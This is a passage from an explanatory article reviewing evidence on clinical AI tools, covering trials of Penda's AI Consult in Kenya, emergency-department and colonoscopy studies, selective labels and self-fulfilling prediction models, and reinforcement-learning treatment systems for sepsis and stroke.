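Penda ran this study with OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. OpenAI paid for the study and selected the physicians. The physicians did not know which visits involved the tool, so they could not deliberately favor it, but OpenAI had an interest in the result and helped analyze it and decide how to report it. The later trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, was more independent, though two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice.

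The studies also differed in how hard Penda pushed officers to use the tool. During the first month of the earlier study, officers with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as officers without it, for whom the software ran silently in the background. Managers then coached individual officers, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and told each officer how their record compared with others'. Unresolved alerts fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew. Agweyu and colleagues added no such incentives.

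The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended. Unless Penda kept the same groups, some officers in the trial's control group had just spent weeks working with the tool. If they had learned from its alerts, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

### Why fewer errors may not show up in patients' health

In the earlier study, the 13 percent reduction meant about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. In the later trial, treatment failed for only about 20 patients per 1,000. Suppose the tool also prevented 72 errors per 1,000 visits in the trial, and one in 14 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure. Failures would then fall by about five per 1,000, which matches the trial's adjusted estimate. The researchers could not distinguish that estimate from no effect.

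Few errors are likely to lead to a recorded failure. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions seen in primary care clear up on their own. A patient who gets an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually be well within 14 days. Untreated high blood pressure can do serious damage, but rarely so soon. Recovery also depends on whether patients can afford their medicine and take it.

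A trial that compares failure rates p₁ and p₂ needs roughly this many patients in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance threshold. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 50 percent more patients than a simple comparison would need, because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes. They also allowed for losing touch with a tenth of the patients. With the same allowances, the formula gives these totals for both groups combined.

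| Failure rate without the tool | Failure rate with the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | about 7,700 |
| 2% | 1.5% | about 36,000 |
| 2% | 1.8% | about 244,000 |

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate and set a target of 9,000 patients. Detecting an effect of the size they estimated would take about four times as many. Hospitalization and death are even rarer, and the researchers report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

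The trial also had too few failures (196 in total) to show who benefits. The researchers found no evidence that the tool's effect differed between children and adults, but they could have detected only a large difference.

Changes are easier to detect among sicker patients. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, cites a US study of 6,848 people with pneumonia in which the odds of dying within 30 days were 38 percent lower with decision support. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a hospital alert that automatically summoned a rapid response team when a model classified a patient as deteriorating. Mortality was lower with the alert, but this is an association, and other changes at the hospital may have contributed. Unlike AI Consult, the alert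 brought a team to the bedside without waiting for a clinician to accept its advice. This could matter because most of the red alerts in Kenya lost some or all of their effect at the step where a clinician had to accept the advice.

### Use that fell during the shift

In emergency departments, researchers have measured accuracy and speed more often than patients' health. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) reports that nurses with an AI triage tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and that patients moved through the department faster.

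*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports no clear gain in speed from SHAKED, an LLM-based system. The four-week trial covered 1,138 patients in two emergency units, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .077).

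Physicians' use of the system fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study. Within a shift, each additional hour cut the odds that a physician would open it by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 38 percent). At that rate, a physician who opened it for 68 percent of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 36 percent after four hours and 13 percent after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. Fatigue could explain the decline within a shift, but so could the department getting busier during the day. Neither readily explains the decline over the course of the study, since shifts presumably did not get longer. Physicians may have tried the system out of curiosity and then kept using it only where they found it useful. For example, they used it more readily when consulting radiology.

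The developers have made larger claims. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports their claim that in six months at Rambam hospital in Haifa, the system cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The four-week study is better evidence because it had a comparison group, although the two units may have differed in ways other than the software.

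Penda had a similar problem with its first version of AI Consult, which ran only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60 percent of visits. The later version checks every visit automatically, so a tired officer still sees the red alerts, even if she does not act on them.

### Skill without the software

Physicians who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it, an effect known as deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced software that marks suspicious spots.

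Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4 percent) before exposure to AI and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. It persisted after adjustment for differences between patients, but the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked without AI throughout. Unmeasured differences between patients, seasonal changes or other factors may therefore explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues conclude only that exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

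A newer study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

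| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group appears to have kept more than half of its gain after losing the software. Most of what it appears to have kept comes from a change in who did the procedures, the same kind of distortion as in the Kenyan figures. Three endoscopists with low detection rates did 299 of the group's 678 procedures in the first phase but only 56 of 476 in the last. Even if every endoscopist had returned to their original rate, this shift would have raised the group's average to 35.8 percent. After accounting for who did the procedures, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting improvement and no loss.

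The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian study's confidence interval for experienced endoscopists includes a fall of about 5 points. A true loss of 3 to 5 points would be compatible with both studies, although one counted adenomas and the other polyps by size. The Norwegian study had no group that never used AI, so other changes over its three and a half years could have hidden a loss or a gain.

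In Kenya, Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which an officer's first entry triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent during their study. The officers may have become better clinicians or learned to write notes that did not trigger alerts. Switching the tool off and rating the same officers' decisions again would help show which happened.

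## Outcomes that are missing or changed by the decision

To learn from results, a physician or a model needs information on how each patient fared and how the patient would have fared under a different decision, but hospital records never contain both. A test result exists only if someone ordered the test, and a treatment can prevent the event that a model predicted.

### Patients nobody tested

Statisticians call outcomes "selective labels" when they exist only for patients whom someone chose to test, treat or follow up. Developers have to decide how to handle the other patients, and many count the untested ones as healthy.

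Suppose 10 percent of the patients in each of two groups have a disease. Physicians test a random 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, and find the disease in 4 percent of all patients in group A and 2 percent of all patients in group B. If developers count the untested patients as healthy, the disease appears twice as common in group A. The missing tests distort the records much as the missing spending did in the care management program.

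The error can sustain itself. If the hospital now divides its tests in proportion to recorded illness, group A gets twice as many tests as group B. This was the original split, so next year's records will again show 4 and 2 percent. If the hospital had started by testing group B twice as often, the records would have supported that split instead.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that many sepsis prediction models treat untested patients as negative because the definition of sepsis relies on laboratory results. They also show that unequal testing does not always make a model less accurate for one group. If the two groups have the same recorded features and the same risk at each value of those features, the model in the example would predict 3 percent for everyone, which is equally too low for both groups. A gap in accuracy can arise if physicians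 under-test the group at higher risk, or if the same symptoms indicate different risks in the two groups.

In the example, training only on tested patients would give the right answer, 10 percent in each group, because patients were chosen for testing at random. But physicians usually test the patients they are worried about, and a model that learns only from those patients may greatly overestimate the risk of untested patients.

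### Heart attacks that physicians did not look for

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied untested patients without guessing their test results. They used records of 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Physicians tested for a blocked heart artery in 2.9 percent of the visits, either with a stress test or by threading an instrument into the arteries. Of the tested patients, 14.6 percent then received a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to such treatment, using 16,405 pieces of information, all available at the start of the visit.

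Over-testing was the easier problem to detect because tested patients have results. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life gained, below a common cost-effectiveness limit of $150,000. But among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, the cost was about $1.35 million, and 62 percent of all tests exceeded the limit.

Physicians also left untested many patients whom the model rated as high-risk. The model's predictions alone could not show that this was a mistake. If the predictions were accurate, there would have been 2,738 undetected blockages among high-risk untested patients in the evaluation data. Physicians had found 266 blockages in that data, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider the larger number implausible. Physicians had information that the model lacked, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When the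 researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of those patients.

They therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage among untested patients in the next 30 days. Under clinical guidelines, physicians should consider testing when the risk of such an event exceeds 2 percent. In the two highest of ten risk bands, 8.3 percent of untested patients had such an event.

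Physicians might have recognized the danger in untested high-risk patients but judged them too frail for treatment. In that case they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and guides other care. The researchers therefore excluded everyone who had received an ECG. Among the remaining untested patients at highest risk, 4.3 percent had an adverse event, so physicians seem to have overlooked the danger in some of them.

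Comparing shifts provided more direct evidence, because some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others and patients did not choose their team. On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better. But among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of about a third.

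That reduction is suspiciously large. On a Monday evening, for example, high-risk patients had a 19.9 percent chance of being tested on the shifts that tested most and a 16.8 percent chance on those that tested least. For those 3 extra tests per 100 patients to prevent 2.5 deaths, most of them would have had to save a life. Another estimate in the paper implies a gap of at least 14 percentage points between shifts, but even then as many as one extra test in six would have had to save a life. Chance may have inflated the estimated reduction, or teams that test more may also give high-risk patients better care in other ways.

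The evidence that under-testing occurs is stronger than the evidence on how common it is. The researchers estimated that the number of patients who should have been tested but were not was between 15.6 and 99.5 percent of the number tested, depending on the assumptions. They found both errors again in data on 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients.

Telling physicians to order fewer tests would reduce unnecessary testing but leave more high-risk patients untested, since physicians on low-testing shifts also tested fewer high-risk patients. Better predictions could reduce both errors. A model with 49 variables best matched physicians' decisions to test, whereas one with 224 variables best matched the test results, which suggests that physicians consider too few signs of risk. They also gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

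### Recoveries that nobody could observe

A missed heart attack often becomes apparent later. But if physicians withdraw life support from a patient in a coma, the patient dies, and nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken up. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that if the prognosis was wrong, physicians can't learn from the mistake.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,431 died after physicians withdrew life support or, in some cases, from organ failure or another arrest. The researchers asked 38 experts, in groups of three or four, to estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if life support had continued. In 64 percent of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1 percent or more.

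Most of the estimates were lower than that figure suggests. The median was below 1 percent, and all the experts agreed on a chance of at least 1 percent in only 16 percent of cases. The experts knew that each patient had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere, possibly because they shared the outlook behind the original decisions.

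*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital where physicians continued life support for some patients despite a poor prognosis. None of these patients made an unexpected late recovery, which is somewhat reassuring. But physicians there usually observed patients for at least seven days before deciding. In the study by Elmer and colleagues, physicians who withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis did so after a median of about three days.

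A model trained to treat all these deaths as failures to recover would partly learn when physicians give up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the experts' estimates to test alternatives. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well predicted quite different chances of recovery for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Training a model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. A hospital that compares models only on known outcomes may therefore see little difference between them, even if they disagree about the patients for whom physicians most need advice.

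### Predictions that change the outcome

Even when every outcome is known, a prediction can change outcomes by changing treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical center that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor grows, and treats only the patients expected to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. Those patients die sooner as a result, which makes the model's predictions appear correct.

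Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts survival, this is the probability that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of surviving than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model f that recommends treatment for a patient with features x whenever f(x) exceeds a cutoff. They define two properties:

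- The model is self-fulfilling if its AUC after the hospital starts using it is at least as high as before.
- The model is harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse than under the earlier treatment policy.

A self-fulfilling model is not necessarily harmful, but the one in this invented example is. Groups A and B each have 100 patients, and treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points in both.

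| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with treatment | 80% | 50% |
| Survival without treatment | 60% | 30% |

The hospital used to treat everyone, so a model trained on its records predicts 80 percent survival for group A and 50 percent for group B. Of the 200 patients, 130 survived and 70 died, which makes 9,100 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. In 4,000 pairs, the survivor came from A and the patient who died came from B, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,100 pairs, both patients came from the same group, so they tied, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The AUC is (4,000 + 2,050) / 9,100, or 0.66.

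The hospital then reserves treatment for patients with predicted survival above 60 percent. Group A still gets it, but group B does not, and survival in group B falls to 30 percent. There are now 110 survivors and 90 deaths. Of the 9,900 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died, the model ranks 5,600 correctly and ties 3,700. The AUC rises to 0.75, so the model appears to have improved even though twenty more patients have died.

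A model's AUC can also fall because the model helps patients. Suppose the hospital previously treated nobody and now uses a model to find and treat patients at high risk of death. Survival in group B rises from 30 to 50 percent, while group A stays at 60 percent. Because the two groups' survival rates are now closer, the AUC falls from 0.65 to 0.55. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw this model even though it saved 20 lives, and would keep the earlier model that led to 20 more deaths.

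van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the effect of using a model can be inferred from the change in AUC under certain conditions. The hospital must have treated everyone or no one before, the model must divide patients into two groups and treat only one, and the mix of patients must stay the same.

| Treatment before the model | Patients the model selects for treatment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
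|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Those with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Those with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

Only one group's treatment changes in each row, so the AUC rises when that group's outcomes move away from the other group's and falls when they move closer. The model's accuracy on old records doesn't affect this. If treatment helps everyone and the hospital gives it only to patients with a good prognosis, the model is always self-fulfilling. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful models' AUC rose by more than 0.1.

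Hospitals rarely treat all patients alike before introducing a model, and other changes can affect the AUC at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore offer the table as a way to look for past harm and do not recommend it as a routine test.

### Models that stay calibrated

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens, so that half of the patients it gives a 50 percent chance of survival do survive. The model in the example was calibrated on the old records but not after the hospital began using it, because it still predicted 50 percent survival in group B when only 30 percent survived. Checking calibration after the hospital began using the model would have revealed this problem, which the AUC did not show.

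van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. In their setting, a model that was calibrated before use stays calibrated afterwards only if, for every group of patients, one of two things is true: the group's treatment did not change, or the treatment has no effect on the predicted outcome. A model that changes who gets an effective treatment must therefore lose calibration, whether it helps or harms patients.

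The researchers conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. This is too strong if treatment has harms that the predicted outcome doesn't capture. If radiotherapy did not prolong some patients' lives, a model that led doctors to withhold it from them would stay calibrated and still benefit them by sparing them the side effects.

### What retraining does

When a model loses calibration, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent records. In the example, the retrained model would predict 80 percent survival for group A and 30 percent for group B. Its predictions would match the outcomes exactly, and its AUC would be 0.75. Group B would still fall below the 60 percent cutoff and get no treatment. Retraining would correct the loss of calibration, which was the only sign of harm. The recent records would include no treated patients from group B, so they couldn't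 show that half of the group could survive with treatment.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop. In its hypothetical case, a model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9 percent chance of survival. Their hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a chance of at least 10 percent. The transplant patients go without it and die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. If ECMO had improved, the hospital would not discover that such patients could now benefit.

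Retraining can also make a successful model less accurate, because the new outcomes reflect the treatment it prompted. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Physicians can lower the risk with aspirin. If they give it to women with high scores, fewer of those women develop the condition. A score retrained on these results would underestimate the risk of similar women, who might then not get aspirin.

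Repeated retraining may eventually produce a stable score, but that score can still lead to poor treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with full treatment. If physicians treat more intensively when the score is higher, the score could settle at 30 percent, prompting a milder treatment that leaves the patient with a 30 percent risk. The prediction would be accurate, but the patient's risk would be three times what full treatment could achieve.

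One model can also distort the records used to train another. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) simulated retraining a model, introducing one model after another, and using two models at once. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the simulation used intensive care data on kidney injury and death, and showed that models can impair both their own performance and that of other models. If physicians prevent kidney failure because of an alert, for example, some patients survive even though a separate mortality model predicted their deaths. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, one of the researchers recommends that hospitals track which patients' care a prediction has affected.

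### What physicians learn from their own results

Physicians who follow a model's advice also change the evidence they learn from. Suppose an AI labels 100 patients "highly sensitive" to a drug and another 100 "less sensitive", but the labels are meaningless. In both groups, 70 percent recover with the drug and 20 percent without it. A physician who trusts the labels gives the drug to 80 percent of the "highly sensitive" group and 60 percent of the other.

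| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 56 of 80 recover | 42 of 60 recover |
| Untreated | 4 of 20 recover | 8 of 40 recover |
| All patients | 60 of 100 recover | 50 of 100 recover |

More patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group only because of the physician's own choices about whom to treat, but this makes the AI seem right. She has to compare treated and untreated patients within each group to discover that the drug raises recovery by 50 percentage points in both.

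In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues described earlier, the 105 physicians who believed an AI's false labels faced the same problem. At the rates they prescribed the drug, about 65 percent of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" would recover, compared with 48 percent of the others.

In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 out of 100 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

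Both groups recovered equally often, so total recoveries can't explain the difference in this experiment. The physicians may instead have remembered patients who took the drug and got better. At these prescribing rates, they would have seen about 16 such patients in the "highly sensitive" group and 8 in the other. Physicians who gave the drug more often to "less sensitive" patients also tended to rate it as more effective for them. This fits the explanation, but these physicians may have prescribed the drug more often because they already believed it worked.

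Some physicians may also have misunderstood the rating. If they took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered, the right answer would have been 70, close to the average rating for the "highly sensitive" group in both experiments. But treated patients in the other group also recovered 70 percent of the time, so this misunderstanding does not explain why physicians rated the drug lower for that group.

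Believing the AI may have been reasonable. The disease and the drug were fictitious, so the physicians had no medical knowledge they could use to challenge the labels, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. However, the physicians in the study saw every outcome immediately, whereas an emergency physician may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home.

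In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes toward AI did not predict how often they gave the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought the system was. A physician who is sceptical of AI may therefore make the same biased judgment as an enthusiastic one.

### How to recover the missing outcomes

The most reliable way to measure a model's effect is a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without it, like the Kenyan one. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this design. In the survival example, 50 percent of group B would survive without the model and 30 percent with it. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial would need about 90 group B patients in each arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting this harm, and more after accounting for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Comparing only AUCs could miss the harm with any number of patients.

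A trial may take years, and the hospital may have retrained the model by then. Developers often retrain sepsis models, for example. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing data to make trials of successive versions cheaper.

A hospital can also randomize during everyday use by keeping a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom physicians see no score. According to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), comparing these patients with everyone else shows the effect of the score, and retraining only on their records keeps that effect out of the next version of the model. Patients who had a score but received no treatment are not a substitute, because the scores influenced who was treated.

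*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) notes that patients in the hold-out set miss any benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that hold-out sets can still be the more ethical choice, because the alternative is a less accurate score for everyone. Under their assumptions, the total cost of the best hold-out policy grows in proportion to the number of patients raised to the power of two-thirds. A health system with eight times as many patients would have four times the total cost, or half as much per patient.

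A hold-out set does not solve the problem of missing tests, because physicians still decide which of its patients to test. A model retrained on the two groups at the start of this section would still learn rates of 4 and 2 percent. To find the true rates, the hospital would have to test a random sample of the patients whom physicians would have left untested. That may be acceptable for a blood test, but not for a procedure that threads an instrument into the heart's arteries.

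Following up untested patients avoids that risk, but it assumes that missed disease will become apparent and that the hospital will learn of it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had national records of deaths but saw other events only if patients returned to the same health system, so they probably undercounted the harm. A hospital that compared groups this way could be misled if patients in one group more often went elsewhere for later care.

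Researchers can also try to estimate from existing records how patients would have fared under each treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues favor models of this kind, but when the data do not come from a randomized trial, the models assume that the records contain every important factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This assumption can fail badly. In the heart-attack study, adding one missing source of information, the ECG, lowered nearly everyone's predicted risk.

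To estimate a model's own effect from records, researchers also need to know whether clinicians saw its advice. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes between having a model installed, considering its recommendation and following it. Even if researchers can reconstruct an old prediction, that does not show that anyone read it.

Differences between clinicians can reveal some of the missing outcomes without a trial. Suppose one physician tests 20 of 100 patients and finds 6 blockages, while a colleague with similar patients tests 40 of 100 and finds 9. If the colleague tests everyone the first physician would have tested plus 20 more, the 20 extra tests found 3 blockages, or 15 percent. This estimates how many blockages the first physician misses by testing fewer patients.

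The calculation works only if patients were assigned to the two physicians at random and the physicians differ in how readily they test but not in whom they consider most at risk. If the colleague is better at choosing patients, the extra blockages she finds do not show what an additional test would find. Comparing later deaths also assumes that the physicians' patients receive equally good care in every other respect. If even the physician who tests most readily never tests a certain kind of patient, the comparison provides no information about such patients.

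## Treatment systems trained on a reward

A patient in intensive care needs a series of treatment decisions, and each one changes the patient's condition before the next. In reinforcement learning, a program searches for the rule for the whole series that earns the highest reward, a number that stands in for a good result. To compare rules, the program has to estimate how patients would have fared under treatments they did not get.

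### States, actions and rewards

In sepsis, blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Physicians raise it with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Reinforcement learning describes their decisions in five terms:

- The state is what the hospital knows about the patient at one moment, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
- The action is the treatment the patient gets next, such as a dose of fluid.
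- The reward is the number the program receives after an action. It may be zero until the end of the stay.
- The policy is the rule that selects an action in each state. Physicians' usual practice is also a policy.
- The value of a policy is the total reward that patients treated under it would earn on average.

In symbols, with r₀ for the reward after the first action and r₁ for the reward after the second:

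value = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, 100 points that arrive 14 steps later count as 87.

The choice of reward can change which treatment a program chooses. Suppose a large dose of fluid restores blood pressure within four hours but strains the lungs, and 70 percent of patients survive. A vasopressor works more slowly, but 75 percent survive. A program rewarded for blood pressure after four hours would choose the fluid, but one that gains 100 points for each survivor and loses 100 for each death would choose the vasopressor, which averages 50 points per patient, compared with 40 for the fluid.

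The program works backward from the end of the stay to find out which early actions lead to survival. If patients in a certain state usually survive, any action that tends to bring patients into that state gains value. The program can't try bad doses on patients the way a program learning a board game can try bad moves, so it has to learn from records of what physicians did. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that such records cover only some combinations of state and treatment.

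### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one US hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to sort patients into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The program gained 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and lost 100 if the patient had died. The test hospitals had no 90-day records, so the researchers used survival to discharge instead.

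In the test hospitals, the estimated value was 56.9 for physicians' treatment and 84.5 for the AI's policy. The paper concluded that the AI's value was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". The AI recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians gave. Patients received vasopressors 17 percent of the time, but would have received them 30 percent of the time under the AI's policy.

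If discounting is ignored, these values correspond to survival of about 78 and 92 percent, so deaths would fall by nearly two-thirds. That would be an extraordinary result. The researchers noted that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed.

Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI's recommendations. This is weak evidence that the recommendations were better, because a patient who never needed a vasopressor and never got one would match a recommendation of zero and would probably have survived anyway.

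### Testing a policy that nobody followed

Researchers could not safely try the AI's policy on patients, so they used off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how patients would have fared under a treatment rule that physicians did not use. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to agree with the new policy. At each step, the researcher divides the probability that the new policy would choose the patient's actual treatment by the probability that physicians would choose it. Multiplying these ratios over all steps gives the patient's weight, w. If G is the patient's total reward, the weighted version used for the AI Clinician is

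estimated value = sum of (w × G) / sum of w

Suppose physicians gave a drug to 10 of 100 similar patients, and the new policy would give it to all 100. The 90 untreated patients get a weight of 0, and the 10 treated patients each get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, so the estimate for all 100 uses the outcomes of only 10. If 8 of those 10 survived, the estimated survival rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

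The number of useful records shrinks much faster when each patient involves several decisions. If physicians agree with the policy half the time at each of 14 steps, only one patient in 16,384 will have received the recommended treatment at every step. The 79,073 test admissions would contain only about five such patients.

The effective sample size shows how far this has gone:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

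The effective sample size in importance sampling equals the number of patients if all weights are the same. If ten patients have a weight of 1 and an eleventh has a weight of 10, it is about 3.6. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) concludes that importance-sampling methods are unreliable for evaluating sepsis treatment.

The patients who keep their weight may also be unusual. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reported that a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors usually scored higher than the physicians did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method discards every patient who received either treatment, so it scores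 that policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that this selection could not explain the AI's score, because the AI recommended more vasopressor than physicians gave.

Their reply explains the no-drug result, but it also means that the method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care. We cannot tell from the AI's higher doses which patients its own score depended on. The researchers also noted that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended treatment. That makes a single recommendation less unusual, but at that rate of agreement, almost no patients would match over many steps.

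They had a stronger answer to Jeter and colleagues, whose attempt to reproduce the system used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. They also defended survival as the reward because trials of different blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality.

The two groups partly agreed about the length of the time steps. Blood pressure can collapse within minutes, and Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four-hour steps are coarse. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Policies with one- or two-hour steps did best overall under one of two training methods. But Sun and Tang also evaluated the policies by importance sampling, and shorter steps require multiplying more ratios for each patient, which can make the estimates less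 reliable.

### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how the reward can produce a misleading gain. The study used records of 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals from 2018 onward with a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The program chose among six drug strategies for preventing clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. Most of the reward came from the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

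Importance sampling was useless here because the effective sample size was 0.21 percent of the patients. Rhee instead used fitted Q evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the total reward under a given policy. This method uses every record, but it has to extrapolate when few patients received the recommended treatment. A simpler method uses the values the program calculated while choosing its treatments, but those estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as the ones from fitted Q evaluation. A program that picks the treatment with the highest estimate will often pick one whose estimate is too high.

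Rhee began with a reward typical of such studies:

final reward = −mRS/6 − 0.3 × [died] + 0.1 × [mRS of 0 or 1]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the estimated value of the AI's policy was 0.0069 higher than that of the physicians' policy (p = 0.048). Rhee then subtracted 0.2 points from the reward if a patient's condition worsened markedly within 72 hours, and the estimated difference rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

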